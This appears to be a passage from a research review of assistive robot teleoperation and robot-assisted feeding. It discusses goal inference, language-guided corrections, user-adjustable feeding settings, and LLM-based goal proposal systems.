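Continuity can also help when the destination is uncertain. *Recognition, Prediction, and Planning for Assisted Teleoperation of Freeform Tasks* (Hauser, first presented in 2012 and extended in a 2013 journal article) describes an assistant that uses the user's input to estimate the type of task and its continuous parameters, such as the position the user wants to reach. A planner keeps updating the robot's motion as these estimates change.

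A cup that nobody listed is less of a problem for such an assistant, because the cup's position is still one of the possible values. An error of 2 centimetres in the estimate puts the help off by the same distance. The assistant in the feeding study, by contrast, kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot.

The detour would still mislead an assistant whose only task type was "reach a position". While the user steers toward (3, 5) to get around the laptop, every point further along that line fits the input, so the assistant would infer a destination somewhere on it, perhaps where there is no object. When the user turned toward cup A, the estimate could move gradually instead of jumping between cups. But the assistant would be revising its estimate of the destination, when the user's only unusual wish was about the route. To represent that wish, the designer would have to add a task type with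 a parameter for it, such as the passing distance. The task types would still form a list, even though their parameters can vary continuously.

### Adding features and words

Scaling down the update protects the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it doesn't add the missing feature. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey avoid a fixed list of features. Their robot learns the reward from scratch, with no assumptions about the task, by combining demonstrations, corrections and the person's choices between motions. The robot is then no longer limited by features the designer left out, but it also has no built-in feature like "distance from the laptop" to help it learn from a single push.

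Language can supply a feature directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that people usually think of features in terms of meaning, which makes words a better way to specify them than demonstrations. Its system, FLEX, uses language models to turn spoken or written corrections into edits that add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific or hide one that is irrelevant. For example, a robot that knows only "distance from the laptop" might broaden this feature to include a phone. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much the edited features matter. Merker and colleagues tested a similar division of labour, but in their study the robot, rather than the person, named the feature.

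Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine words with the push itself. The person corrects the arm and says something like "stay away from the cones", the example in their driving tests. One language model marks which features the remark is about. A second suggests how far each weight should shift and how confident it is. In terms of costs, the update is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \frac{v_i s_i}{v_i + s_i}\,\Delta\Phi_i + \frac{v_i}{v_i + s_i}\,\mu_i$$

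where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change in the feature caused by the push and $\mu_i$ is the shift that the language model suggests. $v_i$ sets how freely the weight may change, and is very small for features that the remark isn't about. $s_i$ is the uncertainty of the suggestion. When $s_i$ is very large, the words drop out and the formula becomes Bajcsy and colleagues' rule with a learning rate of $v_i$.

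Suppose the user in the first example says "lower" while pressing the arm down and accidentally dragging it toward the laptop. For height, let $v$ and $s$ both be 0.25 and the suggested shift be 5. The push and the words then contribute 2.5 each, so the weight rises to 5, as it did before. The remark isn't about the laptop, so $v$ for distance might be 0.0025. If the language model suggests no shift for that feature, the accidental drag raises its weight by at most 0.02 instead of 2. Unlike the one-at-a-time rule, this method works even if the accidental change is larger than the intended one.

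Abi Nader and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm that had to avoid a block on the way to its goal. The average error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with pushes and words. Using the words only to select the relevant features barely reduced the error, to 0.100, so in this task the gain came from the suggested shifts. The result therefore depends on how well a language model can convert a remark into a number. A version that took the whole update from the language model did just as well, at 0.043, although the language model still received a description of what the push had changed.

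In a pilot with a real arm and twelve expert users, both versions with language again learned more accurate weights than the version with pushes alone. Users corrected the arm with a SpaceMouse, a small controller they pushed and twisted, so they didn't have to touch the robot. That matters for people who can't reach or push an arm, though they still need enough hand control to use the device. Each correction took about three to six seconds to process, mostly for recording and transcribing speech and querying the language models. In Bajcsy and colleagues' study, the whole motion lasted 15 seconds, so an arm that kept moving could be well past the laptop before such a correction took effect. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to reduce the delay to less than a second.

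Fifteen non-experts tried the method in a driving simulator with a steering wheel. They found it more understandable than learning from steering alone (p = .023) and ranked it higher (p = .022), but they didn't find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. Here too, combining steering and language produced more accurate weights than language alone (p = .015). The non-experts often gave indirect instructions, such as "move to the right lane", that didn't correspond to any one of the robot's features. In those cases the method relied more on how they had turned the wheel.

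## Speed and care in robot-assisted feeding

In Javdani and colleagues' robot feeding study, the assistant had to work out which bite the user wanted. Once the food is on the fork, the goal set contains only the user's mouth, so Bayes' rule gives that goal a probability of 1 whatever the user does. The robot may still misjudge the mouth's position from its camera image, but that is an error in perceiving the scene rather than in inferring what the user wants.

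Nearly everything else the user cares about is manner: how fast the fork approaches, where it stops, how much food is on it, when the next bite comes and how the transfer feels. People's preferences vary widely. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and identified 46 types of request. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until just before it reached their head. Another had to eat slowly because of a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe.

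### Who could adjust what

Most of the evidence comes from four projects. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) asked people to rate different versions of help from a robot arm that fed them pieces of fruit. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) connected a language model to Obi, a commercial feeding robot, so that people could tell the robot what to do. FEAST is a robot arm that feeds people, brings them drinks and wipes their mouths. Users change its behaviour by speaking or typing. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes an arm with a settings menu on the user's phone or tablet.

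| Study | Who ate | Where | What they could adjust | What they did adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 10 people with mobility impairments | Laboratory | Fork angles and timing in some trials; researchers set the speed | They rated set versions |
| Padmanabha and colleagues | 11 older adults without disabilities | Independent living facility | Speed, acceleration, scoop depth, pause between bites | Mainly speed and scoop size |
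| Jenamani and colleagues | 2 people with motor impairments | Their homes, 6 meals | Speed, waiting times, dipping depth, signals, retraction, voice prompts and more | All of these |
| Nanavati and colleagues, first study | 6 people with motor impairments | Cafeteria, offices, conference room | Stopping distance, one automatic step | Stopping distance, on request |
| Nanavati and colleagues, second study | 1 of those 6 | His home, 10 meals | Stopping distance, speed near the mouth, arm positions, automatic steps | Mainly arm positions, which he checked at every meal |

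In the home studies, both FEAST users cleared their plates or ate until they were full, and both said they had more control over the meal than with their professional caregivers. One also found it easier to convey preferences to the robot. An occupational therapist who hadn't helped develop FEAST then set up ten realistic scenarios and preferred the adjusted robot to the default in all of them. Nanavati and colleagues' home user ate all ten meals with the robot. In six of them, the robot brought at least 80% of the bites to his mouth without him steering it.

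All three home users are also co-authors who helped design the systems, so they knew far better than most people what they could ask for. Researchers were present and stepped in 18 times over FEAST's six meals, mostly because of a damaged marker on the mug and network faults. VoicePilot's participants felt very much in control (median rating 7 out of 7), but they could all feed themselves. Padmanabha and colleagues chose them because their age made them more like the intended users than earlier testers had been.

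### Speed, distance and comfort

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared a slow and a fast setting when participants ate alone and when they were talking with a caregiver. They found no significant difference between the speeds. People eating alone tended to rate the fast setting higher, even for safety. During conversation, the ratings were closer, and the slow setting tended to be rated safer. With only ten participants, these trends are weak evidence, but it makes sense that someone who isn't watching the fork would want it to come more slowly.

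The two settings also differed in more than one speed. On the fast setting, the joints turned four times as fast for most of the motion (0.8 radians per second instead of 0.2), but only twice as fast while approaching the face (0.2 instead of 0.1). A high rating for "fast" could therefore mean that people liked a quick approach or that they were tired of waiting for the robot to pick up the fruit. One participant said the approach speed was good but that selecting and picking up the food was slow. Describing this participant's preference would take at least two speeds, as it would for the person in the FEAST interviews who wanted speed only until the last moments. Nanavati and colleagues' menu has a separate setting for speed near the mouth.

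The stopping distance is a preference for some people and a requirement for others. One FEAST user, who has multiple sclerosis, likes to lean forward to take a bite. The other has a spinal cord injury and can barely move his head, so he can't eat food that stops in front of his mouth. FEAST stops outside the mouth by default and goes inside only on request. When it goes inside, it switches to a controller that yields to contact and keeps following the head as it moves.

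Comfort also depends on the utensil. The first FEAST user ate with a metal fork, and the second with a soft silicone one that is safer inside the mouth. In *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), four care-home residents with mobility limitations and several occupational therapists compared a new utensil design with a traditional spoon on the same robot. A robot that learned only from its own motion would have no feature for the utensil's material.

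### From "slower" to a number

The robot can act on the word "slower" without a model of how users behave, as long as it has a suitable setting to adjust. In FEAST, each skill, such as picking up a bite or bringing it to the mouth, has parameters, each with a set of allowed values. Speed can be low, medium or high, and the wait before the robot picks up a bite on its own can be from 5 to 100 seconds.

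When the user makes a request, a language model receives it with a description of the skills and returns one or more proposed changes. The software checks that the named skills and parameters exist, and if they don't, it asks the model again, up to three times. Then it checks each value:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v \in D_i \\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, $v$ is the proposed value and $D_i$ is the set of values the designers consider safe. If $v$ is outside $D_i$, the robot keeps the old value and reports a failure. Finally, a language model writes the user a short summary of the changes. VoicePilot is similar, but its language model writes a few lines of code, which can set the speed or scoop depth before moving the arm. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021) also used people's stated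 preferences to set a robot's speed and how much it talked, in feeding and dressing tasks with able-bodied users.

A request to go faster or slower can fail on the first try because it doesn't specify by how much. Padmanabha and colleagues asked each participant to get one scoop of food quickly, and only 6 of the 11 felt the robot had done this after their first command. One said that "the change in speed seemed to be not great". In an earlier version, the language model could pick any speed from 0 to 80 degrees per second, and the unpredictable changes confused people. A scale from 0 to 5 made the changes more consistent, but it leaves open how much each step should change the speed. If the levels are evenly spaced, each step is 16 degrees per second, so going from 4 to 3 cuts the speed by a quarter, while going from 2 to 1 halves it. With FEAST's three levels, a robot at medium speed can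 only drop to low, whether the user asks for "slightly slower" or "much slower".

A correctly chosen parameter value may still not give users what they asked for. Six VoicePilot participants had trouble getting the scoop size they wanted. They cared about the amount of food on the spoon, but the parameter described the spoon's path, so the robot turned "larger" into a deeper scoop. Obi has no camera and could not detect how much food was left, and the same depth brings up less from a nearly empty bowl.

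### How far a request reaches

"Slower" can apply to this bite, this food, the approach or the whole meal, and people rarely say which. A similar ambiguity arose when one FEAST user asked to press a button at the end of a sip instead of nodding, and the language model also made the change for the fork and the mouth wiper. The user noticed the mistake because the summary mentioned all three tools, but had to ask the robot two questions about its settings and make several attempts at a correction before spelling out a rule for each tool.

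Sometimes a parameter is too broad. The same user wanted more ranch dressing on the potato wedges and less on the chicken. FEAST has one setting for dipping depth, so the user had to keep changing it between bites. The program had nowhere to store a preference that depends on the food, so a clearer request wouldn't have helped. This resembles the problem of a missing feature, except that the user can see what is missing and say so.

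### Requests that meet a limit

The allowed values protect the user from a language model's mistakes, but they can also block harmless requests. During a meal with a companion, the FEAST user with multiple sclerosis set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing on its own. They kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation, and said they would set a much longer wait next time. If this timer has the same range as the wait before picking up a bite, 100 was already the maximum, and the software would reject a longer wait even though it would endanger nobody.

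The home user in Nanavati and colleagues' study wanted the fork to approach from below his eyeline. He tried changing the position from which the arm starts its approach, but the fork always came at eye level. This may be because the arm's camera has to see his face from the starting position, and the fork then travels in a straight line to his mouth. The designers chose a straight line to make the motion easy to read and reassuring, but their idea of a comfortable approach conflicted with the user's, and the menu had no setting for the shape of the path.

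He did find a way around the robot's face detection, which was so unreliable in some lighting that he didn't want the robot to come near his eyes on its own. He set the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, and then moved the arm himself with one button. Nanavati and colleagues hadn't anticipated this use of the setting.

Other limits should hold whatever the user prefers. Nanavati and colleagues' robot arm stops moving toward the user's face if it meets a force of more than 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. The robot shouldn't raise that limit even if the user wants faster bites.

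### Preferences that change during a meal and in company

The right settings may change both within a meal and between meals. Jenamani and colleagues note that users often have to readjust bite size within a meal because the food changes consistency, and the same scooping distance then picks up less. In this case the user still wants the same bite size, but the robot needs a different scooping distance to produce it. In the interviews, people also expected their preferences to vary with their energy during the day and with the progress of their illness. Nanavati and colleagues' user enjoyed the robot's pace at dinner but felt rushed at breakfast, when he thought he should be working.

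Eating with others affects how people want to control the robot, as well as how fast they want it to move. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, people rated voice control higher than a web page when they ate alone (p < .001 on most questions) and the web page higher when they ate with someone (p < .05 on most questions). Both FEAST users turned off the robot's voice prompts when they ate with others. The usual signal for a bite was an open mouth. One user changed this to holding the mouth open for longer, so that talking wouldn't trigger the robot. The other kept the usual signal after finding that it required opening the mouth wider than talking did. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) argues that a robot at a shared table has to fit in with the conversation and the group's behaviour as well as help physically.

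### Asking and inferring

A direction-based user model can't register speed, as the detour example showed, and a user can't ask for "less ranch on the chicken" or "don't talk" by pushing a joystick. A sentence or a menu can express all of these, but the user has to speak or make selections, often while eating. One of Nanavati and colleagues' campus participants controlled his phone by voice, so before sending the arm away he had to finish chewing, which took about 30 seconds per bite, and wait for a pause in the conversation. His bites took a median of 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 60 to 75 seconds for the four participants who used touch or a stylus. The home user began every meal by checking his settings, and expected that if setup took too long, his caregivers would reasonably decide to feed him themselves.

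People also can't ask for what they don't know is possible. When visitors at a disability awareness event tried an early version of VoicePilot, they were unsure what they could say and wary of experimenting. Padmanabha and colleagues added an instructional video and a sheet of example commands. These help, but they steer people toward requests the designers have already thought of.

Not everyone wants to decide everything. In a second study with the same ten people, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a robot that asked the user to choose how to spear the food, how to angle the fork at the mouth and when to approach. They compared it with versions that automated one of these choices. Ratings showed no significant preference among the versions, and automating a single choice didn't seem to save effort. The researchers also made the robot start its approach five seconds late in some trials,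 and nobody noticed. One participant disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command and leave the rest to the robot, but said "what I do want to control is the speed". A designer could therefore save users effort by asking about speed and leaving the fork's angle to the robot, though one person's view is weak evidence for dividing the choices that way.

These systems mostly let users set the manner of feeding rather than inferring it. They are good evidence of what an assistant would have to represent, such as a speed for each stage of the motion or a dipping depth for each food, but much weaker evidence of how well it could infer these settings from behaviour.

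Timing is the main exception. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) points out that commercial feeding robots make the user trigger every bite, which is inconvenient in company and hard for people with cognitive disabilities. It develops a system that predicts when to feed someone who is eating with others. According to the research project's poster, *NRI Collaborative Research Robot Assisted Feeding*, users preferred this learned timing to being fed at fixed intervals or when the robot detected an open mouth.

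*WAFFLE* (2025) infers timing from wearable sensors, which let the robot wait while the user is chewing and start when the chewing dies down. Fifteen people judged whether the timing was appropriate:

| Setting | Fixed interval | Open mouth | Wearable sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| In company | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Two people with motor impairments later tried the sensors on a different robot, and both found the timing appropriate. When people ate alone, inferring the timing from the sensors worked clearly better than using a fixed interval, but so did the simpler rule of waiting for an open mouth. When people ate with others, the sensors did no better on this question than a fixed interval, perhaps because conversation gives people other reasons to pause and makes them less particular about when the next bite arrives.

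Inferred timing can also fail for a particular user. FEAST treated a nod as the sign that someone had finished drinking or wiping their mouth. The user with multiple sclerosis leaned forward and down to reach the straw, which the robot detected as a nod, so it pulled the cup away too soon. The robot misread a movement made for another reason, much as it might misread the detour around the laptop, but here the user could switch to a button, which solved the problem.

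A robot could still ask users for their preferences but require less effort from them. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studies ways to do this for people with paralysis, covering their preferences about speed, how close the robot comes and how often it notifies them. The task is meal preparation, though, and deliberately excludes feeding. The FEAST user who had struggled with the countdown suggested a similar approach for meals, in which they would describe where and with whom they were eating and the robot would propose settings for them to refine. Jenamani and colleagues would base such proposals on the user's past choices.

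The proposals would need more detail than "eating with a friend", such as where the friend sits relative to the arm. When eating with a companion, this user asked the robot to retract after every bite because the arm was between them. The other FEAST user's companion sat straight across the table, with the arm out of the way, and that user sometimes forgot the robot was there.

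## Assistants that use language models to propose goals

A feeding robot has one destination and many possible settings. A kitchen robot also has many possible destinations, because the user may want to open the oven, wipe a plate or put a cup in the sink. If the designer forgets one of these, the assistant can't help with it, as happened with the drawer in Jonnavittula and Losey's trial. Some recent assistants therefore use language models to propose goals while the user works.

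Using a language model to propose goals makes it less likely that a destination is missing from the list of possible goals. It helps much less with manner, because most of these assistants still describe a goal as an action on an object.

### A skill and an object

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that watches someone steer a two-armed mobile robot and offers to finish the current step. It represents the user's intention as a skill and an object, such as "pour" and "the pan". A vision-language model uses the camera image to list plausible combinations, leaving out, for example, putting something down when the gripper is empty. In another call, the model picks one entry from this list, using recent images on which software has marked the gripper and drawn an arrow for its motion.

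Casper makes this second call several times in parallel. If enough of the answers agree, it announces what it proposes to do, and the user accepts or refuses by pressing a key. The user has full control until they accept, and then the robot carries out the skill on its own. Its library has eight skills for moving around, handling objects and opening doors.

Agreement between the answers shows that one goal on the list fits better than the others. If the right goal isn't on the list, the answers could still agree on a wrong one, much as the belief in cup B approached 1 in the detour example. Asking the user for confirmation protects them from this mistake but interrupts them.

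Thirteen able-bodied people tested Casper on three tasks. They fetched a jar of pasta and poured it into a container, carried a toy through a door to a table, and opened three kinds of door. They completed 88.9% of the tasks within the time limit with Casper, compared with 76.4% under direct control. The average time was 218.5 seconds with Casper and 256.0 without assistance.

Two older kinds of assistant did worse than no assistance. One chose the nearest object and succeeded 40.3% of the time. The other updated a Bayesian belief from the hand's distance to each object and succeeded 45.0% of the time. Both could handle only grasping, so Liu and colleagues let Casper choose the skill for them. In separate tests on recorded motions, Casper chose to pour pasta into the pan, while the older methods sometimes chose a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to it.

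This kind of common sense might help with the detour, since a model that can see the laptop might work out that a user who swings to the right is avoiding it and still wants cup A. But Casper can't record that reason because its answer contains only a skill and an object, and the robot computes its own motion from the object's position. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet support precise motion paths or styles.

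An assistant can still recognize a difference in manner if each manner has its own skill. In the door task, people could push one of the doors open or press its accessibility button. Casper could tell these apart because its library contained a skill for each.

### A list that changes during the task

The assistant that Fu and colleagues presented in September 2026 considers several possible goals at once and replaces them as the task goes on. They describe it as a particle filter, a method that tracks something hidden, here the user's goal, with a changing set of weighted guesses.

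A language model receives a written description of the scene, with each object's label, position and orientation, and a record of the goals the user has completed or rejected. The program requests many proposals in parallel, each in the form ACTION(OBJECT), such as Open(Oven).

The program merges proposals that describe the same action on the same object, so "open the oven" and "open the oven door" would count as one goal proposed twice. It goes through the proposals in order and calculates

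$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. The result estimates the chance that another proposal would repeat an earlier one. The program stops at 0.95 and drops the goals that came up only once.

Suppose the first of 20 proposals is Push(Microwave), and of the rest, 12 are Open(Oven) and 7 are PickUp(Sponge). After the twentieth, $\hat C$ is 0.95. Push(Microwave) drops out, and the starting probabilities are 12/19, or 0.63, for Open(Oven) and 7/19, or 0.37, for PickUp(Sponge).

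This calculation measures whether the language model has begun to repeat itself, not whether the list contains what the user wants. The rule removes unusual goals, so it would remove the goal of a user who does want to push the microwave aside. The next round of proposals may bring that goal back, especially if the user's input fits none of the goals on the current list.

The program then updates its belief using the joystick input. For each goal, it compares the direction of the user's input, averaged over one second, with the direction in which the robot would move to help. It uses the same exponential formula as the detour example, but the robot's direction comes from program code, so it needn't point straight at the object. The code for Open(Oven), for instance, lines up the gripper with the door and then pulls. If a goal has no code, the program assumes a straight line to the object.

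A language model writes the code from basic functions, such as moving the hand to a pose, and the robot stores it under the goal's label. Once the belief in a goal passes 0.8, the robot runs the matching code and blends its command with the user's. The user always opens and closes the gripper. When the goal is complete, the robot reduces the user-steered path to a few waypoints, which the language model uses when it next writes or revises the code for that goal.

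### The study with three scenes

Fu and colleagues had 12 people from a university campus work through three tabletop scenes under direct control and with each of three assistants. One was the researchers' own, and the others were Casper and SAPS, which blends the joystick with a pretrained robot policy. For two scenes, the researchers gave their own assistant and Casper suitable skills and trained SAPS on demonstrations. In those scenes, their assistant succeeded more often and took less time than the other two.

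Nobody had prepared the assistants for the third scene. Fu and colleagues' assistant started with an empty skill library, so users had to steer the whole task themselves on the first attempt. By the third attempt, they succeeded every time. SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time, although users had told it the goal aloud. But people attempted this scene three times only with Fu and colleagues' assistant, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

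Success rates and completion times were similar with the assistant and under direct control, but people spent less time operating the joystick with the assistant. Eleven of the 12 preferred the assistant, and the other preferred direct control. Users complained that Casper "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal", which doesn't fit well with its results in the earlier study. The two studies used different robots, tasks and language models, and the results of both favored the researchers' own system.

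None of the measures concerned the manner of the motion. A trial counted as a success if the person finished within 90 seconds, and the questionnaire covered how well the robot inferred goals, how much it helped, how intuitive it was and whether it improved.

### Putting a cup down gently

Judging from its design, the system could lose information about how a task should be done, though Fu and colleagues don't report such a failure. If a user wants to put a cup down gently, the language model might propose both "put the cup down" and "put the cup down gently". The program would probably merge the two into Place(Cup), because the action and the object are the same.

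A language model also merges the proposed goals, so it might sometimes keep the gentle and ordinary versions separate. But the joystick input wouldn't distinguish them, because both versions bring the hand down to the same spot and the update ignores how hard the user pushes. The robot's beliefs in the two versions would stay in the proportion in which the language model proposed them. If these were the only goals and nine in ten proposals left out "gently", the robot would give the ordinary version a probability of 0.9 and help with that, however carefully the user moved.

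Verbs can express some differences in manner. Throwing a bottle of mustard and putting it down have separate labels, as do pouring and placing. Adverbs and constraints such as "keep the glass level" are more likely to be left out. The scene description also gives the model no particular reason to propose that constraint, because a full glass and an empty one can have the same label, position and orientation.

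### What survives when the user steers

Elsewhere, the design leaves the user some control over manner, mainly because the robot's share of control is only 0.1. In the spoon example from the beginning, equal shares doubled the user's speed of 4 centimetres per second, but a robot's share of 0.1 raises it only to 4.8. The assistant still doesn't infer that the user wants to go slowly, but it can't speed them up much.

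The assistant also stops helping when the input points away from every goal, so a user who pulls back because the arm is moving too fast can switch the help off. This test is cruder than Zurek and colleagues' check of how badly each goal fits. The program treats opposition as evidence that the goal or the help is wrong, so the language model may start proposing other goals when the user only wanted the arm to move more slowly toward the same goal.

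The robot could learn a route from corrections. In the detour example, suppose the user has steered around the laptop to cup A once, and the robot's new code for that goal includes a route through (3, 5). If the user takes the same route again, the belief in A after four inputs is 0.54, compared with 0.02 when the robot expected a straight line. That is still too low for the robot to start helping, but the robot no longer favours cup B. The robot might also keep making the detour after the laptop is gone, unless the language model has identified the reason for it.

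It is less clear whether a correction preserves timing, because Fu and colleagues say that the robot compresses each path into waypoints but don't specify whether these include times or speeds. Suppose the user takes 7 seconds to lower a cup 25 centimetres in a straight line, covering the first 20 at 10 centimetres per second and the last 5 at 1 centimetre per second. If the program keeps only the points it needs to reproduce the shape, it keeps the two ends and drops the point where the user slowed down.

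If times were added only to those two points, the robot would lower the cup at a steady 3.6 centimetres per second and put it down more than three times as fast as the user did. The program would also have to keep the point where the user slowed down, even though the path doesn't bend there, and the functions available to the language model would have to let it set a speed.

### Goals as sentences

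An assistant could describe the goal in a free sentence instead of using labels. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to do this from images of a robot under human control. The model writes one sentence for the current action, such as "pick up the apple", and another for the action's purpose, such as "put the apple on the plate". They point out that Casper infers only the current step, which isn't enough to determine whether the apple should go on a plate or to a person.

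On recordings the model hadn't seen, its sentences had an average similarity of about 0.82 to the correct ones, where 1 means identical in meaning. The best untrained model scored below 0.6. In five tasks on a real robot arm, the user approved the predicted purpose and a robot policy then continued the task. People spent 34.6% less time steering than when GPT-4o made the predictions. The policy moved more slowly than a skilled operator, so the tasks didn't always finish sooner.

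A goal written as a free sentence can include "gently", but the training does little to teach the model to include it. Another model proposed the action descriptions from each recording's instruction and first images, and people checked about half the recordings. If someone moved carefully but the instruction didn't mention it, the description rarely would either.

The model also has trouble detecting speed. In the tests, it receives four images per camera, evenly spaced between the start of the action and the present. If one person takes two seconds to bring a cup halfway to the table and another takes eight, both at a steady speed along the same path, the model receives the same four images for both.

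### Saying how to move

Users can avoid this problem by speaking while they steer. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, let a spoken or typed remark change what a two-axis joystick does. If the user says "tilt down a little bit", the same stick that was carrying a book toward a shelf now turns the book. The user still supplies the motion:

$$a = B z$$

Here $z$ is the joystick input, which has two numbers, and $a$ is the arm's motion, which has six. The matrix $B$ converts the joystick input into the arm's motion. A neural network computes $B$ from the latest remark and, when the remark refers to objects, from their positions. A language model decides whether the positions are needed, as they are for "towards the blue marker" but not for "to the left".

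Twelve university students used the system for tasks such as opening a drawer and watering a plant. They completed significantly more tasks with it than with a version that accepted only the initial instruction or with a robot that worked by itself after the instruction. The system learned from 50 demonstrations of whole tasks and less than two hours of recorded corrections.

The user controls the arm's speed by how hard they push, so pushing half as hard moves it half as fast. Saying "slower" wouldn't slow it down, though. The columns of $B$ always have length 1, so a remark can change which way the arm moves for a given push but not how far. The system also uses only the latest remark. Even if it had learned how to follow "keep it level", a later "to the right" would replace that request until the user pressed a button to cancel the newer remark.

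Cui and colleagues also report, as a limitation, that some participants relied so heavily on corrections that they did most of the task one axis at a time. This is much like the mode switching that assistance should spare them, except that they used spoken commands instead of a button.

A more recent system can represent speed and force directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, start from a planned motion in which every waypoint has a time, a position, a speed and a force. A language model turns the user's remarks into changes to these numbers. "Go slower" halves the speed, and a request can also apply near one part of the body. For "go faster near my wrist", the speed is multiplied by

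$$1 + (k-1)\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the wrist, $k$ is the size of the change and $\sigma$ is 7 centimetres. With $k = 2$, the robot moves twice as fast at the wrist, 1.6 times as fast 7 centimetres away and 1.1 times as fast at 14 centimetres. This avoids having to choose between one speed for the whole motion and a separate setting for every stage, a problem that also came up with the feeding robots.

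Eighteen adults aged 74 to 90 used the system while a robot scratched their arm, fed them or wiped their forearm. The feeding speed was deliberately slow at the start, and they raised it to three or four times that speed. The robot paused while it interpreted a remark, and a change took 1.7 seconds on average. When a remark was unclear, the robot asked what the user meant, and people appreciated this.

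The study also found a problem with using people's ratings to judge manner. In one condition the robot listened and paused but changed nothing. People gave this version low ratings for success at scratching, where the target was visible, but at wiping, where the aim was a comfortable force, they rated it about as successful as the version that did change. Some said they had felt the force change. An assistant that ignored "gently" could therefore get good ratings, so researchers need to measure the force as well as ask about it.

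The robot already has a task and a path in these trials, so the method doesn't have to infer a goal. It could complement an assistant that does, by changing how the robot performs Place(Cup) once the goal is known. The robot could also reuse a person's words in later motions. *MEMO*, the system in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026), stores people's spoken corrections alongside successful pieces of code and uses both when it writes new skills. A stored "lower it slowly" could keep the timing that waypoints might lose, though the robot would still have to decide which other objects and users the correction applies to.

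*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 system by Santos and colleagues in which spoken feedback updates the robot's safety limits while it works. A controller then keeps the robot within the new limits, so "stay away from the laptop" could be treated as a constraint instead of a goal.

### Blending with a policy that follows instructions

*SAPS* (2026) takes the goal in words and leaves manner to the joystick. The robot runs a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motion. When the user doesn't touch the joystick, the policy has full control. When the user does, one of three rules sets the robot's share: it falls to zero, it is fixed at 0.5, or it depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two commands:

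$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

The last rule gives the robot almost all the control when the two commands agree and almost none when they are opposite. That works well if the user's destination differs from the policy's, but less well if the manner differs. The table applies the rules to two constructed cases. In the spoon example, the user commands 4 centimetres per second and the robot commands 12. In the other case, the user steers 31 degrees to the right of the robot's course, and both commands are equally strong.

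| Rule | Robot's share | Speed of the spoon | Direction of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| User takes over (*SAPS*) | 0 | 4 cm/s | 31° to the right |
| Small fixed share (Fu and colleagues) | 0.1 | 4.8 cm/s | 28° |
| Equal shares (*SAPS*) | 0.5 | 8 cm/s | 15° |
| Share based on agreement (*SAPS*) | More than 0.99 | 12 cm/s | Less than 1° |

Under the agreement rule, pushing gently in the right direction barely changes the speed, and steering a modest detour barely changes the route. To move at 31 degrees, the user would have to push at about 86 degrees, nearly sideways. The takeover rule preserves the speed and the route, but only while the user does all the steering.

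Thirteen people tried the rules on a real robot arm, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. They succeeded in 77.4% of trials with the takeover rule, 67.2% with the agreement rule and 64.3% with equal shares. The success rate was 8.3% for the policy alone and 34.5% for people without assistance. In simulation, with 14 people and different tasks, the agreement rule did best at 75.0%, while equal shares did no better than direct control. One of those tasks required users to keep pushing against the policy's motion, and equal shares help least in that situation.

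The paper acknowledges that both forms of blending have the obstacle problem from the detour example, when the user and the policy choose different sides of the obstacle. It suggests that users of the agreement rule first push back against the policy to retreat, and says that such disagreements may need better rules.

In principle, a user could also put manner into the instruction, for example "carry the cup slowly". But in ten simulated tasks where the researchers had moved the objects or changed the instructions, the policy alone succeeded only 15% of the time. Current policies that often fail when the object changes may not respond reliably to an adverb either.

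Other systems reduce the user's words to a target or leave much of the motion to a policy. In *From Perception to Assistance*, software turns the operator's request into a position and orientation for grasping an object, which could represent "by the handle" but not "slowly". *Assistron* takes spoken commands, lets a policy carry out the long reaching motions, and prompts the user to step in when the robot is about to handle something. This reduces the user's effort where policies are most reliable, but the user no longer steers the part of the motion that includes the detour around the laptop.
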